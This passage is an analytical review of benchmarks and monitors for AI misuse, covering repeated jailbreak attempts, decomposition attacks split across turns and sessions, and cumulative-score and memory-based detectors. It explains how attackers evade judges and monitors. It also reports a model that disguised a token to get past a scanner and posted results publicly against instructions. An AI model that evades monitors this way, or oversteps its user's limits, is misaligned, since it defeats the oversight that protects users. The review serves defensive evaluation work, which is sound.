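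The calculation describes a real attacker only if the stored responses come from different attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that one arm of their experiment had in effect repeated a single attempt 100 times, because the prompt was fixed and they had turned off the randomness in the model's answers. They restored the randomness and reran the experiment. They now recommend reporting the median number of distinct responses per goal, divided by the number of attempts. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main results. A low ratio does not necessarily mean that the attempts were the same, since a classifier that blocks every attempt with the same refusal message also produces identical responses.

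The judge's errors also matter more with repeated attempts, because one false positive is enough to mark a goal as reached. Zhang and colleagues compared two judges on the same 310,000 responses: a language model that checked whether a response carried out the harmful request, and a classifier designed to screen conversations. They agreed on 87.6% of responses, with a median kappa of 0.409. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement. The language-model judge had a kappa of 0.68 against the researchers' own labels on 100 responses, but none of those came from a repeated-attempt test. When the two judges' coverage figures differed by at least five points, the classifier's was usually higher.

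Coverage also depends on how severe a response must be to count as a success. In the self-check tests, one attack reached 67 goals on Llama 3.1 8B but produced operationally useful details for only 24 of them. On Qwen2.5 7B, the numbers were 22 and 8. A coverage figure therefore needs a stated severity threshold as well as the number of attempts.

### Image classifiers that remembered queries

An attacker who cannot see how an image classifier works internally can still try to make it mislabel a picture by sending many slightly altered versions and learning from the answers. Each image may look ordinary, but the series is unusually repetitive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a detector that looks for this repetition.

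Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, applied the same detector to attacks that repurpose a classifier for an unrelated task. For each new query, it works as follows:

1. A neural network converts the image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers.
2. The detector checks whether its buffer already holds at least *r* earlier queries. If not, it stores the new query and waits.
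3. Otherwise, it measures the distance from the new query to the stored ones and averages the *r* smallest distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the queries as an attack and the service blocks the account. If not, it stores the query and waits for the next one.

With *r* = 3 and ten queries labelled *a* to *j*, the first query the detector can flag is *d*, which it compares with *a*, *b* and *c*. If it flags *d*, it empties the buffer and cannot flag another query until *h*. If it doesn't, it compares *e* with the nearest three of the four stored queries. Zheng and colleagues empty the buffer after a detection because a blocked attacker would open a new account, and the service would not know that the same person owned both.

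The detector's score is *D*/*Q* multiplied by *r* + 1, where *D* is the number of detections in a series of *Q* queries. Each detection needs at least *r* + 1 queries, so the score is between 0 and 1. Unlike a per-sample score, it can be converted into the number of accounts an attacker loses. If *r* is 49 and an attack needs 10,000 queries, the attacker loses 200 accounts at a score of 1 and 20 at a score of 0.1.

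The threshold determines how often harmless users lose their accounts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set it so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the classifier's training images if they arrived in random order. That is a false-positive rate per query for unrelated images, but real users may upload a burst of photographs of the same object, so the rate per account could be much higher.

*Blacklight* (2020), which proposed a rival detector, found that the 2019 design caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, partly because it reset after each detection. A persistent attacker with several accounts could therefore continue. A detector that flags one query in 50 misses 98% of them, but the attacker still has to replace an account every 50 queries. The low detection rate matters a great deal if accounts are free, but it may not if each one requires a new identity document.

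Later detectors in this family differ mainly in how they measure similarity, and they may reject the matching query instead of banning the account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that defenses such as Blacklight had reduced the success of leading attacks to as low as 0%. But attackers can adapt by preparing on a substitute model and using the real service only for final adjustments. Zheng and colleagues tested such attackers and found that they needed fewer queries and succeeded more often. The detector was less effective against them, though the researchers still considered it a useful deterrent.

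A similarity rule could also catch someone who keeps rewording one request to a language model. It is less suited to decomposition, where the requests in a campaign may cover different subjects and resemble other users' requests more than they resemble each other.

### Penalties and costs

Attempt curves for language models usually leave out the penalty that these image detectors imposed. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker makes 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios and does not lose any later attempts by failing. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that used accounts exempt from bans and needed about 660,000 queries against one company's safeguards and 800,000 against another's. The attack raised many flags, which a per-request test does not count.

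A point on the curve at 100 attempts could represent one account active for an hour or, as in the earlier five-strike example, twenty accounts making five attempts each. The curve also combines attempts the service flagged with attempts the model simply declined. To estimate the effect of a ban, testers need to record which failures would have counted against the account and when they occurred.

Counting the attempts before the first success is a useful start. Zhang and colleagues found that two attacks on an undefended Llama 3.1 8B reached 95% and 89% of goals within 100 attempts. Across three models, among the goals each attack ever reached, the median number of attempts to a first success was under 2 for one attack and between 11 and 25 for the other. If a service flagged both attacks equally often and banned accounts after a few flags, it would stop far more campaigns that used the slower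 attack than the faster one, although the two look similar at 100 attempts.

An extra request may cost a fraction of a cent, while a replacement account may require a payment card, a phone number or a wait for approval. Testers could therefore plot success against money spent or accounts lost, or add a time penalty for each ban. Anthropic already includes bans and rate limits in a simulation of social media influence campaigns, but the simulated social networks impose them on the accounts the model operates. The test therefore measures how well the model keeps a campaign going, not how well Anthropic's own enforcement would stop the person directing it.

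## Benchmarks of multi-turn conversations

Repeated-attempt tests usually start each attempt in a fresh context. In a multi-turn benchmark, each item is a conversation with several turns, so the model and its safeguards have some history to use. The attack success rate is usually the share of conversations in which the attacker gets harmful help.

Much of this work began in 2024, when Crescendo and similar attacks showed that gradual escalation could get harmful answers from models that refused direct requests. One project that year collected 537 human-written attack conversations of 2 to 34 turns. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) reports that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses that had kept the success rate of single-turn attacks below 10%.

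Current benchmarks differ in where the user's messages come from. A fixed transcript contains both sides of an earlier conversation, and the tested model writes only the last reply. A scripted sequence fixes the user's messages, but the tested model writes every reply. In an adaptive conversation, a person or a simulated user reads each reply before writing the next message.

### Fixed transcripts

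OpenAI uses fixed transcripts to test how its models respond to users who show signs of psychosis, self-harm or emotional dependence. The GPT-5.1 system card describes these transcripts as typically very long conversations in which earlier models replied badly. A grading model checks whether the tested model's reply breaks OpenAI's policies, and the not_unsafe metric is the share of replies that don't break them.

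The tested model therefore has to recover from another model's mistakes. This makes the test difficult and easy to repeat, but a model that would have avoided those mistakes gets no credit. OpenAI also built the test sets around cases its models were handling poorly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It uses separate measurements of live use to estimate how common such problems are.

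### Scripted messages

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six messages each, covering 2,665 distinct harmful goals. The researchers trained models to write attacks, tried the attacks on several other models, and kept those that usually worked. This selection partly explains the high success rates. Across five models, first-attempt success rates range from 67.7% to 83.3% with Llama Guard as the judge, and from 26.6% to 80.4% with GPT-4o mini.

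For one small DeepSeek model, the two judges give 83.3% and 26.6% on the same attacks. Human labels support neither figure. Llama Guard marked 60% of that model's harmless responses as harmful, and the GPT judge matched the human labels only 13% of the time.

Other scripted sets cover particular settings. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) contains about 50,000 conversations on medical ethics in Japanese. It generates them with an attacking model and reuses the questions to test other models. In one example, the safety score falls from 10 out of 10 to 1 over three turns. *SafeMT* (2025) has 10,000 samples that combine dialogue with images. In tests of 17 models, attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns rose.

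NRT-Bench avoids the problem of unreliable judges by using a simulator to determine whether an attack succeeds. The attacks target a team of five AI operators running a simulated nuclear control room, and an attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions, each with up to ten messages, against teams built on four models. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the sessions succeeded against each team. No session succeeded against all four teams, but a third succeeded against at least one.

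The attacker that produced these sessions received feedback after each message and adjusted the next one. In a replay test, the attacker can't react to the new team's answers, so Lee and colleagues caution that the results don't show the worst case for each model. The models' failures overlap little, possibly because the models have different weaknesses, but some recorded attacks may also have failed because their later messages no longer fit the conversation.

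### Adaptive conversations

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to play a user and another to play the user's AI companion. Its 1,300 settings cover 13 kinds of harm, such as manipulation and encouragement of self-harm. The simulated user is given the harm being tested and applies pressure, while the companion model receives only its character description and the conversation. A judge counts a conversation as unsafe if the companion shows the target behaviour at any turn.

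The researchers generated separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns with each of ten models. The average unsafe rate was 9.80% at one turn, 19.71% at three, 25.08% at five and 28.14% at seven. Rates varied widely between models, rising from 1.24% to 5.39% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 23.02% to 57.91% for Qwen3 32B.

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so a rising failure rate does not by itself show that the model's resistance weakens. If every turn had an independent 9.8% chance of failure, about 51% of seven-turn conversations would be unsafe, well above the measured 28%. Based on the published shares, roughly 5% of seven-turn conversations first became unsafe at turn one, 11% at turns two or three, 8% at turns four or five, and 4% at turns six or seven. Most failures came after the first reply, so a single-turn test would have missed them, but the risk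 didn't keep rising with each turn.

Simulated users can also make a request safer to answer by clarifying their intentions. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests this over several turns, measuring whether each reply is safe and how much useful information it adds. The paper concludes that models need to get better at updating on genuine clarification rather than lower their safety thresholds across the board. History-dependent safeguards can misjudge a harmless user if they respond only to the suspicious parts of a conversation.

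AI companies also use this format. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on mental-health benchmarks with adversarial simulated users. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Human testers can also adapt, but each conversation takes a person's time, and different models receive different messages.

### DecomposedHarm and monitors that read the conversation

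The benchmarks above mostly test the model that answers. DecomposedHarm, released in 2025, also tests an external monitor that reads the conversation and decides whether to stop it. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, which introduced the dataset, describes 4,634 agent, image-generation and question-answering tasks. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking requests, and attacks using these versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

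The agent tasks adapt an older benchmark of harmful requests, and people checked how each task was split. This part of the dataset has 582 harmful sequences and 583 benign ones. The harmful sequences contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. A label marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

A sequential monitor reads the first request, then the first two together, then the first three, and decides each time whether to raise a flag. It gets credit for a flag at or before the labelled request, and it should not flag benign sequences. With a carefully written prompt, a small language model reached a 93% defense success rate. It outperformed Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini at 90% lower cost and half the delay, and it remained robust when attackers mixed in unrelated harmless tasks.

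Those comparisons involve different models, so they don't isolate the value of reading the history. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, provide a closer comparison. They turned DecomposedHarm's agent sequences into full conversations by having a Gemma model write the assistant's replies and simulate the tools. They then had the same monitoring model read different parts of the conversation and judge different things.

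The table shows results for decomposition attacks with the same Gemma model as the monitor. The third column is the share of harmful conversations flagged when the monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless ones. The last column counts only conversations first flagged at the right time, under the same 10% limit but with the threshold that works best for that column.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | Flagged at the right time |
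|---|---|---|---|
| Current reply only; judges the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation so far; judges the agent's action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Whole conversation so far; judges the combined intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Quotes extracted from the conversation so far | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

When judging the agent's action, the monitor flagged 94.3% of harmful conversations if it also read the earlier conversation, and 78.4% if it did not. This is good evidence that history helps, although a single model wrote all the assistant's replies and tool outputs.

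Timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues define the right time as the period from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the goal. This period lasts a median of ten messages. Nearly all the mistimed flags were early, often on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. DecomposedHarm's scoring gives credit for early flags, so it hides the difference between early and timely ones. The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the Gemma monitor's timely share by about 12 percentage points on average.

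Flagging a conversation early is a bigger problem if the monitor then ends the conversation than if it only adds a note to an account's record. Ending the conversation would interrupt users before the agent had done anything harmful.

When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of those conversations on most of the models tested. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. But a service that counts strikes against users might want to record the user's attempt, so a monitor could score badly on this test and still be useful for deciding when to ban an account.

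### The cumulative-sum monitor

A simpler way to use history is to give each message a risk score and add up the scores. E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, in 1954 to detect changes in industrial processes. Let *s*ₜ be the score of message *t*, and let *k* be an allowance for the risk score of an ordinary message. The running total is

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+s_t-k),\qquad G_0=0,$$

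and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a set level. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long harmless conversation doesn't build up credit that an attacker could use later.

Suppose the allowance is 0.20 and the alarm level is 0.60.

| Message | Score | Score minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
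| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The total passes the alarm level at the fourth message. A filter that blocked single messages scoring above 0.50 would have allowed all four.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues that monitors should accumulate scores this way instead of averaging them. If ten harmless messages scoring 0.05 each came before the four in the table, the average score would fall to 0.14. The cumulative total would stay at zero through the harmless messages, then still reach 0.70.

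The rule works only if scores average above the allowance during an attack, so that the total drifts upward, and below it in harmless conversations. Individual scores don't have to keep rising. In this example, the total stays near zero however long an attack lasts if its messages average 0.15, and it reaches the alarm level after twelve harmless messages that each score 0.25. When these conditions hold, the rule is proven to minimise the worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms.

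*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the cumulative-sum rule in a detector that reads a language model's internal state at each turn. The detector sets the rule's allowance to the average score in harmless conversations. On the main test set, adding the rule lowered the false-positive rate per conversation from 13.8% to 7.9%, but it also lowered the share of attacks caught from 93.8% to 88.7% and the average warning before the first harmful reply from 1.49 turns to 1.11.

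The harmless conversations in that test were probably easier to classify correctly than many real ones. For each attack, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic, and they replaced it if any of three classifiers flagged a turn. Matching the topics prevents the detector from relying on topic alone, but replacing flagged conversations removes harmless users whose messages look suspicious.

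### An audit of the drift assumption

In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested whether attack scores drift upward. They ran 1,000 four-turn attack conversations on each of six open-weight models. The DecomposedHarm work had not specified a rule for adding up evidence across turns, so they chose the cumulative sum. They set the alarm level on separate data to keep false alarms within a set limit.

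| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| Other conversations | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| Total | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The monitor caught 12.1% of the successful attacks. It also raised alarms in 15.1% of the other conversations, so an alarm did not indicate that an attack had worked. Pratap and colleagues attribute the result to how the attacks were written. Each message was polite and looked harmless, so its score stayed in the normal range and did not push up the total.

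The paper calls the other 3,474 conversations clean and treats the 15.1% as a false-positive rate. But the test consisted of attack conversations, so these appear to be attacks that failed. If so, the 15.1% does not measure how often harmless users would trigger the alarm, and some of those alarms could be useful to a service that tracks accounts. The audit would also be an incomplete test of the drift assumption, which concerns the difference between attacks and harmless conversations. The audit does show that scores in successful attacks rarely rose enough to trigger an alarm within four turns.

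The result also combines scores from a keyword scorer, which handled half the conversations, and a language model, which handled the other half. Keywords would miss most reworded requests, so the language model may have done better than the combined figure suggests. But even if it raised all 306 correct alarms, and successful attacks were evenly divided between the two halves, it would have caught only about 24% of the successful attacks in its half.

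The audit's 12.1% and DecomposedHarm's 93% come from different attacks and ways of combining evidence, so they are not results for the same monitor under two conditions. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the figures differ because DecomposedHarm's individual requests were more suspicious. Pramod and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because a monitor that read only the agent's current reply caught 78% of harmful conversations built from DecomposedHarm.

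Adding up per-turn scores can strengthen a weak signal only if the scores already contain one. If the harm lies in the combination of requests, the scorer has to judge each message together with the earlier ones. Before choosing an accumulation rule, a designer can check for this signal by comparing average per-turn scores in attacks with those in harmless conversations on similar subjects.

The audit also supports testing more than one turn. Without any defense, four of the six models refused all 100 single-turn attacks. In the four-turn test, with the monitor running, attacks on those four models succeeded between 5.0% and 75.7% of the time.

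### Long agent runs

An agent can work for hours or days between messages from its user, so much of the relevant history consists of its own actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused access to an internal model designed for such work after it behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token. The model split the token into disguised pieces and reassembled it later, so the scanner never processed it whole. In another, the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted results to a public website, even though its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. Earlier models had given up on that step. A test that ended after a few minutes, or checked each action separately, could have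 missed both problems.

OpenAI built new evaluations from these incidents and added a monitor that reads the whole run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

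In these reruns the model could react to the safeguards, which it cannot do in a fixed transcript, but the reruns are less controlled. OpenAI notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A rerun without an incident may mean that the safeguards worked or that the model never attempted the action. OpenAI gives no counts, so its account is better evidence for the value of evaluating whole runs than for the size of the improvement.

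### Accounts, penalties and base rates

In a multi-turn benchmark, history resets at the end of each conversation. Suppose the attacker in the cumulative-sum example sends the first two messages in one conversation and the last two in another. The total reaches 0.30 in the first and 0.40 in the second, so neither triggers the alarm.

Carrying the total over to the next conversation would restore the alarm only if the attacker sent nothing harmless in between. Two messages scoring 0.05 would each subtract 0.15, reducing the total from 0.30 to zero. Brown and colleagues' buffer of suspicious prompts avoids this problem. Some deployed services also carry information between conversations, as OpenAI does with its safety summaries. The benchmarks CSTM-Bench and FragBench group requests by session or user.

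The usual format also assumes one user per conversation and doesn't record which account was used. It therefore can't test whether a service would connect two accounts that each ask for part of a harmful task, or wrongly combine requests from several people who share an account.

These benchmarks also don't carry penalties from one conversation to the next. Suppose a monitor has a 95.6% chance of stopping each harmful conversation, independently of the others, and every conversation it misses succeeds. That is the best flagging rate in Pramod and colleagues' comparison above. An attacker who can start 20 conversations then has a 59% chance of at least one success. If the service bans the attacker's only account at the first flag, that chance falls to 4.4%, but the benchmark score stays the same, as it did with the five-strike ban.

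Harmful conversations are also far more common in these benchmarks than in real use. They make up half of DecomposedHarm's agent sequences and all of MultiBreak. OpenAI estimates, according to The Decoder, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and about 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. These are shares of users in distress, not of attackers or conversations, but they show how rare the cases a monitor looks for can be.

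A monitor that flags 95.6% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones would be correct in about 91% of its flags on a test with equal numbers of each. If 0.15% of conversations were harmful, only about 1.4% of its flags would be correct.

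## Benchmarks that group requests by session or user

A multi-turn benchmark resets its history when a conversation ends, so it can't test a safeguard that looks for one harmful task spread over several conversations. Three newer benchmarks link requests across sessions. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (2025) groups prompts by user. CSTM-Bench (April 2026) groups sessions into scenarios that a detector can read together. FragBench (May 2026) records the user, session and campaign behind each action an AI agent takes. DecomposedHarm, by contrast, keeps each split-up task within one conversation.

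### Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses

Brown and colleagues designed their dataset around an attacker who has a weak model that they can download and run without safeguards, and access to a strong commercial model that refuses openly harmful requests. In a decomposition attack, the weak model splits a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers.

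The paper measures what the attacker gains from the strong model as misuse uplift. For a set of tasks *T*,

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where *r*_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes by attacking the strong model, and *r*_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. Measuring uplift requires questions that the weak model gets wrong and the strong model refuses. Few existing questions met both conditions. Two Claude Sonnet models, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

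Brown and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, and then applied three filters to the results:

1. Three strong models had to agree on the answer. This left 4,042 of 4,800 candidates.
2. A safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
3. Two weaker models had to answer incorrectly in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions.

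The appendix describes three rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 candidates, not 4,800, so between 0.7% and 1% of candidates survived. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions. The paper uses agreement among the three models as a stand-in for the correct answer to each question. Some evidence suggests that the questions still measure skill. Across ten models, scores on them had a rank correlation of 0.94 with scores on hard biology tests, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

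When asked directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the score mainly reflects refusals. Under the strongest decomposition attack, which allowed 12 calls to GPT-5 per question, accuracy was 50.6%. The best of four other attacks with the same call limit reached 18.7%. Direct questioning also exaggerated the differences between models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76 percentage points higher than GPT-5 when asked directly, but 31 points higher under decomposition.

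The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the misuse uplift, because the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, can get some answers right by guessing. If it scores 25% that way, the uplift is about 26 points. When Qwen2.5-7B also answered the sub-questions itself, it scored between 28% and 33%, so GPT-5's answers added roughly 17 to 23 points.

Uplift also depends on which model the attacker starts with. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, partly because the filters kept only questions that a Qwen3 model and another open model, DeepSeek-V3, answered the same way as GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but its starting score of 34% was low partly because it refused many questions. An attacker who removed its safeguards would probably gain less from GPT-5.

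Brown and colleagues also tested whether splitting a question improves a model's reasoning. Splitting lowered accuracy on WMDP questions, which the strong model answers without refusing, so the gain on the new questions seems to come from avoiding refusals.

### Testing the per-user detectors

The same questions supplied prompts for a test of history-dependent safeguards. The test treated sub-questions derived from the new dataset as harmful and those derived from WMDP as harmless. Attackers and harmless users therefore asked about similar technical subjects, which makes the test harder than one where harmless users ask about unrelated topics such as recipes.

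Brown and colleagues simulated each user's history by drawing 10 to 400 prompts at random. A harmless user's prompts all came from the harmless pool, while each of a harmful user's prompts had a fixed chance of being harmful. A detector that read only the latest prompts worked when half of a harmful user's prompts were harmful, but failed when harmless prompts displaced the harmful ones from the span it read. The alternative was the buffer of suspicious prompts described earlier.

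When a fine-tuned Llama Guard, a safety classifier, read the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. The larger Llama 3 70B had a lower AUC for single prompts, at 0.71, but a higher one for users, at 0.86. Some of the increase may come from scoring users instead of prompts, since a harmful user usually gives the detector several harmful prompts to find.

The results are much weaker at a threshold that catches most attackers. When one in ten of a harmful user's prompts was harmful and the threshold caught 90% of the harmful cases, 18.7% of the buffer's flags were correct. The paper lists the other 81.3% as a false-positive rate, but this is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless users who were flagged.

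The buffer's precision also stayed between 13% and 19% as harmful prompts became rarer, even at one in 4,000, which Brown and colleagues interpret as robustness. But at that rate, a harmful user with 400 prompts would have only about a 10% chance of having sent any harmful ones. If the histories in this test were no longer than that, most "harmful" users had sent no harmful prompts for the detector to find. The steady precision may therefore mostly reflect how common harmful users were in the test.

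Under the paper's definition, a detector succeeds if it flags an attacker before the harmful task is complete. Random samples of prompts can't test this because they don't follow one task from start to finish. The AUC measures how well a detector separates two kinds of history, but measuring time to detection would require campaigns with their requests in order.

### CSTM-Bench

Azarafrooz built CSTM-Bench from scenarios in which people send requests to an AI agent over many sessions. Each agent has one of seven written policies, which determines whether a series of requests counts as an attack. A customer-support agent, for instance, may discuss orders but must not share credentials.

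The benchmark has 26 attack types, with one scenario for each. Each attack scenario contains 22 to 40 messages, nearly all in separate sessions. On average, about four of the messages carry part of the attack, and the rest are routine work. In some types, each step builds on the last. In others, the pieces look unrelated until someone puts them together, or a sensitive item passes through a harmless-looking summary that hides where it came from.

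Each version of the benchmark also has 28 harmless scenarios. Fourteen are easy and contain only ordinary work. The other 14 are hard and imitate the pattern of an attack but stay within the agent's policy. For example, a long run of approvals might end with one more request for approval, or two agents might each receive half of a legitimate instruction. Reporting the two groups separately shows whether a detector reacts to what users ask for or only to the pattern.

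The benchmark has two splits of 54 scenarios each. In the dilution split, attack messages sit among harmless ones, but a model reading one session at a time can still spot every attack. To make the cross-session split, Azarafrooz ran a judge on each session separately and had a second model reword the 113 sessions the judge flagged. The rewording had to keep concrete details, such as file paths and web addresses, that could connect sessions. The second model got 90 of the sessions past the judge within six tries. The judge then flagged no sessions in 12 of the 26 attack scenarios.

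Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The per-session judge reads each session alone and flags the scenario if it flags any session. The full-log reader receives every message in order and gives one verdict. The memory reader also gives one verdict, but from a selection of at most 50 messages. On the dilution split, the per-session judge caught all 26 attacks, the full-log reader caught 23 and the memory reader caught 25.

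The table shows results on the cross-session split. It divides the attacks by whether the judge still found at least one session suspicious. The harmless scenarios are the same in both splits.

| Detector | Attacks with a suspicious session (14) | Attacks with none (12) | All attacks caught (26) | Easy harmless flagged (14) | Hard harmless flagged (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 14 | 0 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
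| Full-log reader | 8 | 5 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Memory reader | 13 | 6 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

### Why more log did not mean more detection

The full-log reader had all the information the other two detectors had, but it caught the fewest attacks. It did not run out of space, since the longest log filled about 15% of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

In six scenarios, the judge flagged at least one session when it read that session alone, but the full-log reader, which read the same session among 20 or more others, wrongly classified the scenario as harmless. Azarafrooz explains that most of the log looked like authorised work after the rewording, so a few odd requests were not enough to change a verdict on the whole log. The judge avoids this problem because it never weighs a suspicious session against the harmless ones. However, it raises more false alarms,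 since every extra session is another chance to make a mistake.

The memory reader first removes some of the harmless material. For each policy, a model writes examples of permitted requests, and the system converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then measures how far each new message is from those examples, leaves out the close ones, and adds the rest to the memory, starting with the most unusual. If the memory exceeds 50 entries, the system merges similar ones.

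No attack scenario had more than 40 messages, so the memory never filled up and the merging step never ran. The better results must come from leaving out ordinary messages, from putting unusual ones first, or from the different instructions given to the model that read the selection. Azarafrooz lists as an open question how much of the effect comes from the memory and how much from the instructions. The results also don't show how well a 50-message memory would handle an account with thousands of messages.

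In the table, the memory caught six more attacks than the full-log reader, but five of those came from the group in which one session was already suspicious. When no single session was suspicious, the memory caught six of 12 attacks and the full-log reader caught five. The memory was therefore much better at preserving a warning sign that one session already contained, but hardly better at finding attacks that were visible only across sessions. Flagging every scenario that either of the other two detectors flagged would also have caught 19 attacks, but with at least 12 false alarms instead of the memory's three.

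The counts are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 54% to 86% for the memory reader's detection rate and from about 32% to 68% for the full-log reader's. Both read the same scenarios, so a paired comparison is more informative. The memory reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and the reverse happened once. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz describes all the benchmark's results as directional.

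The rewriter also targeted only the per-session judge. Its rewording evaded the full-log reader too, which is unsurprising because both use the same model. An attacker who knew about the memory might write messages similar enough to permitted requests that the system would leave them out of it.

CSTM-Bench's main detection measure is the share of attacks flagged before the harmful step, but in every published result it equals the share flagged at any time. The full-log and memory readers produce a result only after processing the whole scenario, and the scoring then treats every part of a flagged attack as detected. Some attack types have no labelled harmful step, so any detection counts as being in time. The figures therefore don't show that a service could have stopped 19 attacks in time. Even within single conversations, the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested raised their first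 flag at the right time in at most about half of decomposition attacks.

The benchmark also has a combined score, which gives a 30% weight to how little the memory changes between messages, because a stable memory takes less compute to process. The full-log reader has no memory, so it receives a placeholder score of 100% for stability. As a result, it gets a higher combined score than the memory reader in both splits, despite catching fewer attacks and raising more false alarms. The separate detection and false-alarm rates are therefore better for comparing the two readers.

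### A second test of bounded memory

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested a similar memory on 336 scenarios grouped by user ID. The memory kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks, and a model gave one verdict on them together. This method caught 72.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that read each session separately. About 95% of the method's flags were correct. These results are stronger evidence that linking sessions helps, though the scenarios cover few kinds of harm.

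Their own detector, Magnet, tracks which components of an attack each user has obtained, rather than choosing which messages to keep. Experts first list the components of each attack they are concerned about. A model then reads the assistant's answers in each session and marks which components they supplied. Magnet combines these marks into one inventory per user. If one session supplied components 1 and 3 and another supplied 3 and 4, the inventory contains 1, 3 and 4. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of any attack's components.

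Harmless sessions can't remove anything from the inventory, and repeating a request adds nothing new. Overall, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, only slightly more than the memory. The difference was larger when Isak and Dressman copied one attack session many times. The memory's detection rate was 59% without extra copies and 64% to 71% with 5 to 15 copies. It fell to 44% at 20 copies, when duplicates can fill all 20 places. Magnet's rate ranged from 62% to 73% across these tests.

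The expert list is also Magnet's main weakness, because the detector can recognise only attacks that someone has already broken into components. The inventory could grow for harmless users with wide interests, because it keeps every component permanently. A high school teacher who used an account for several years might collect many components that have ordinary uses. A test with long, harmless account histories would measure how often this happens.

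### FragBench

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) started from reports of 24 real cyber campaigns, including an espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In 13 campaigns, there was direct evidence that the attackers used a language model. In five, the evidence was indirect or came from malware that nobody had seen in use, and in the other six, AI use was unconfirmed.

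The researchers wrote a prompt for each campaign and had a model split it into 4 to 16 fragments. They then made 100 variations of each campaign by changing details such as file names and addresses, which gave 25,400 fragments before any changes in style. Each fragment goes to the model as a separate request with no shared conversation.

Fragments had to pass two tests. First, a safety judge read each fragment on its own, and if the judge refused it, another model rewrote it for up to ten rounds. This raised the share of fragments that passed from about 60% to nearly 100%. Second, an agent carried out the fragments in an isolated environment, and a checker decided whether together they achieved the campaign's goal. The researchers repaired and resubmitted sets of fragments that failed. The second test matters because a request can become so vague that it passes the judge but no longer gets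 the agent to do anything.

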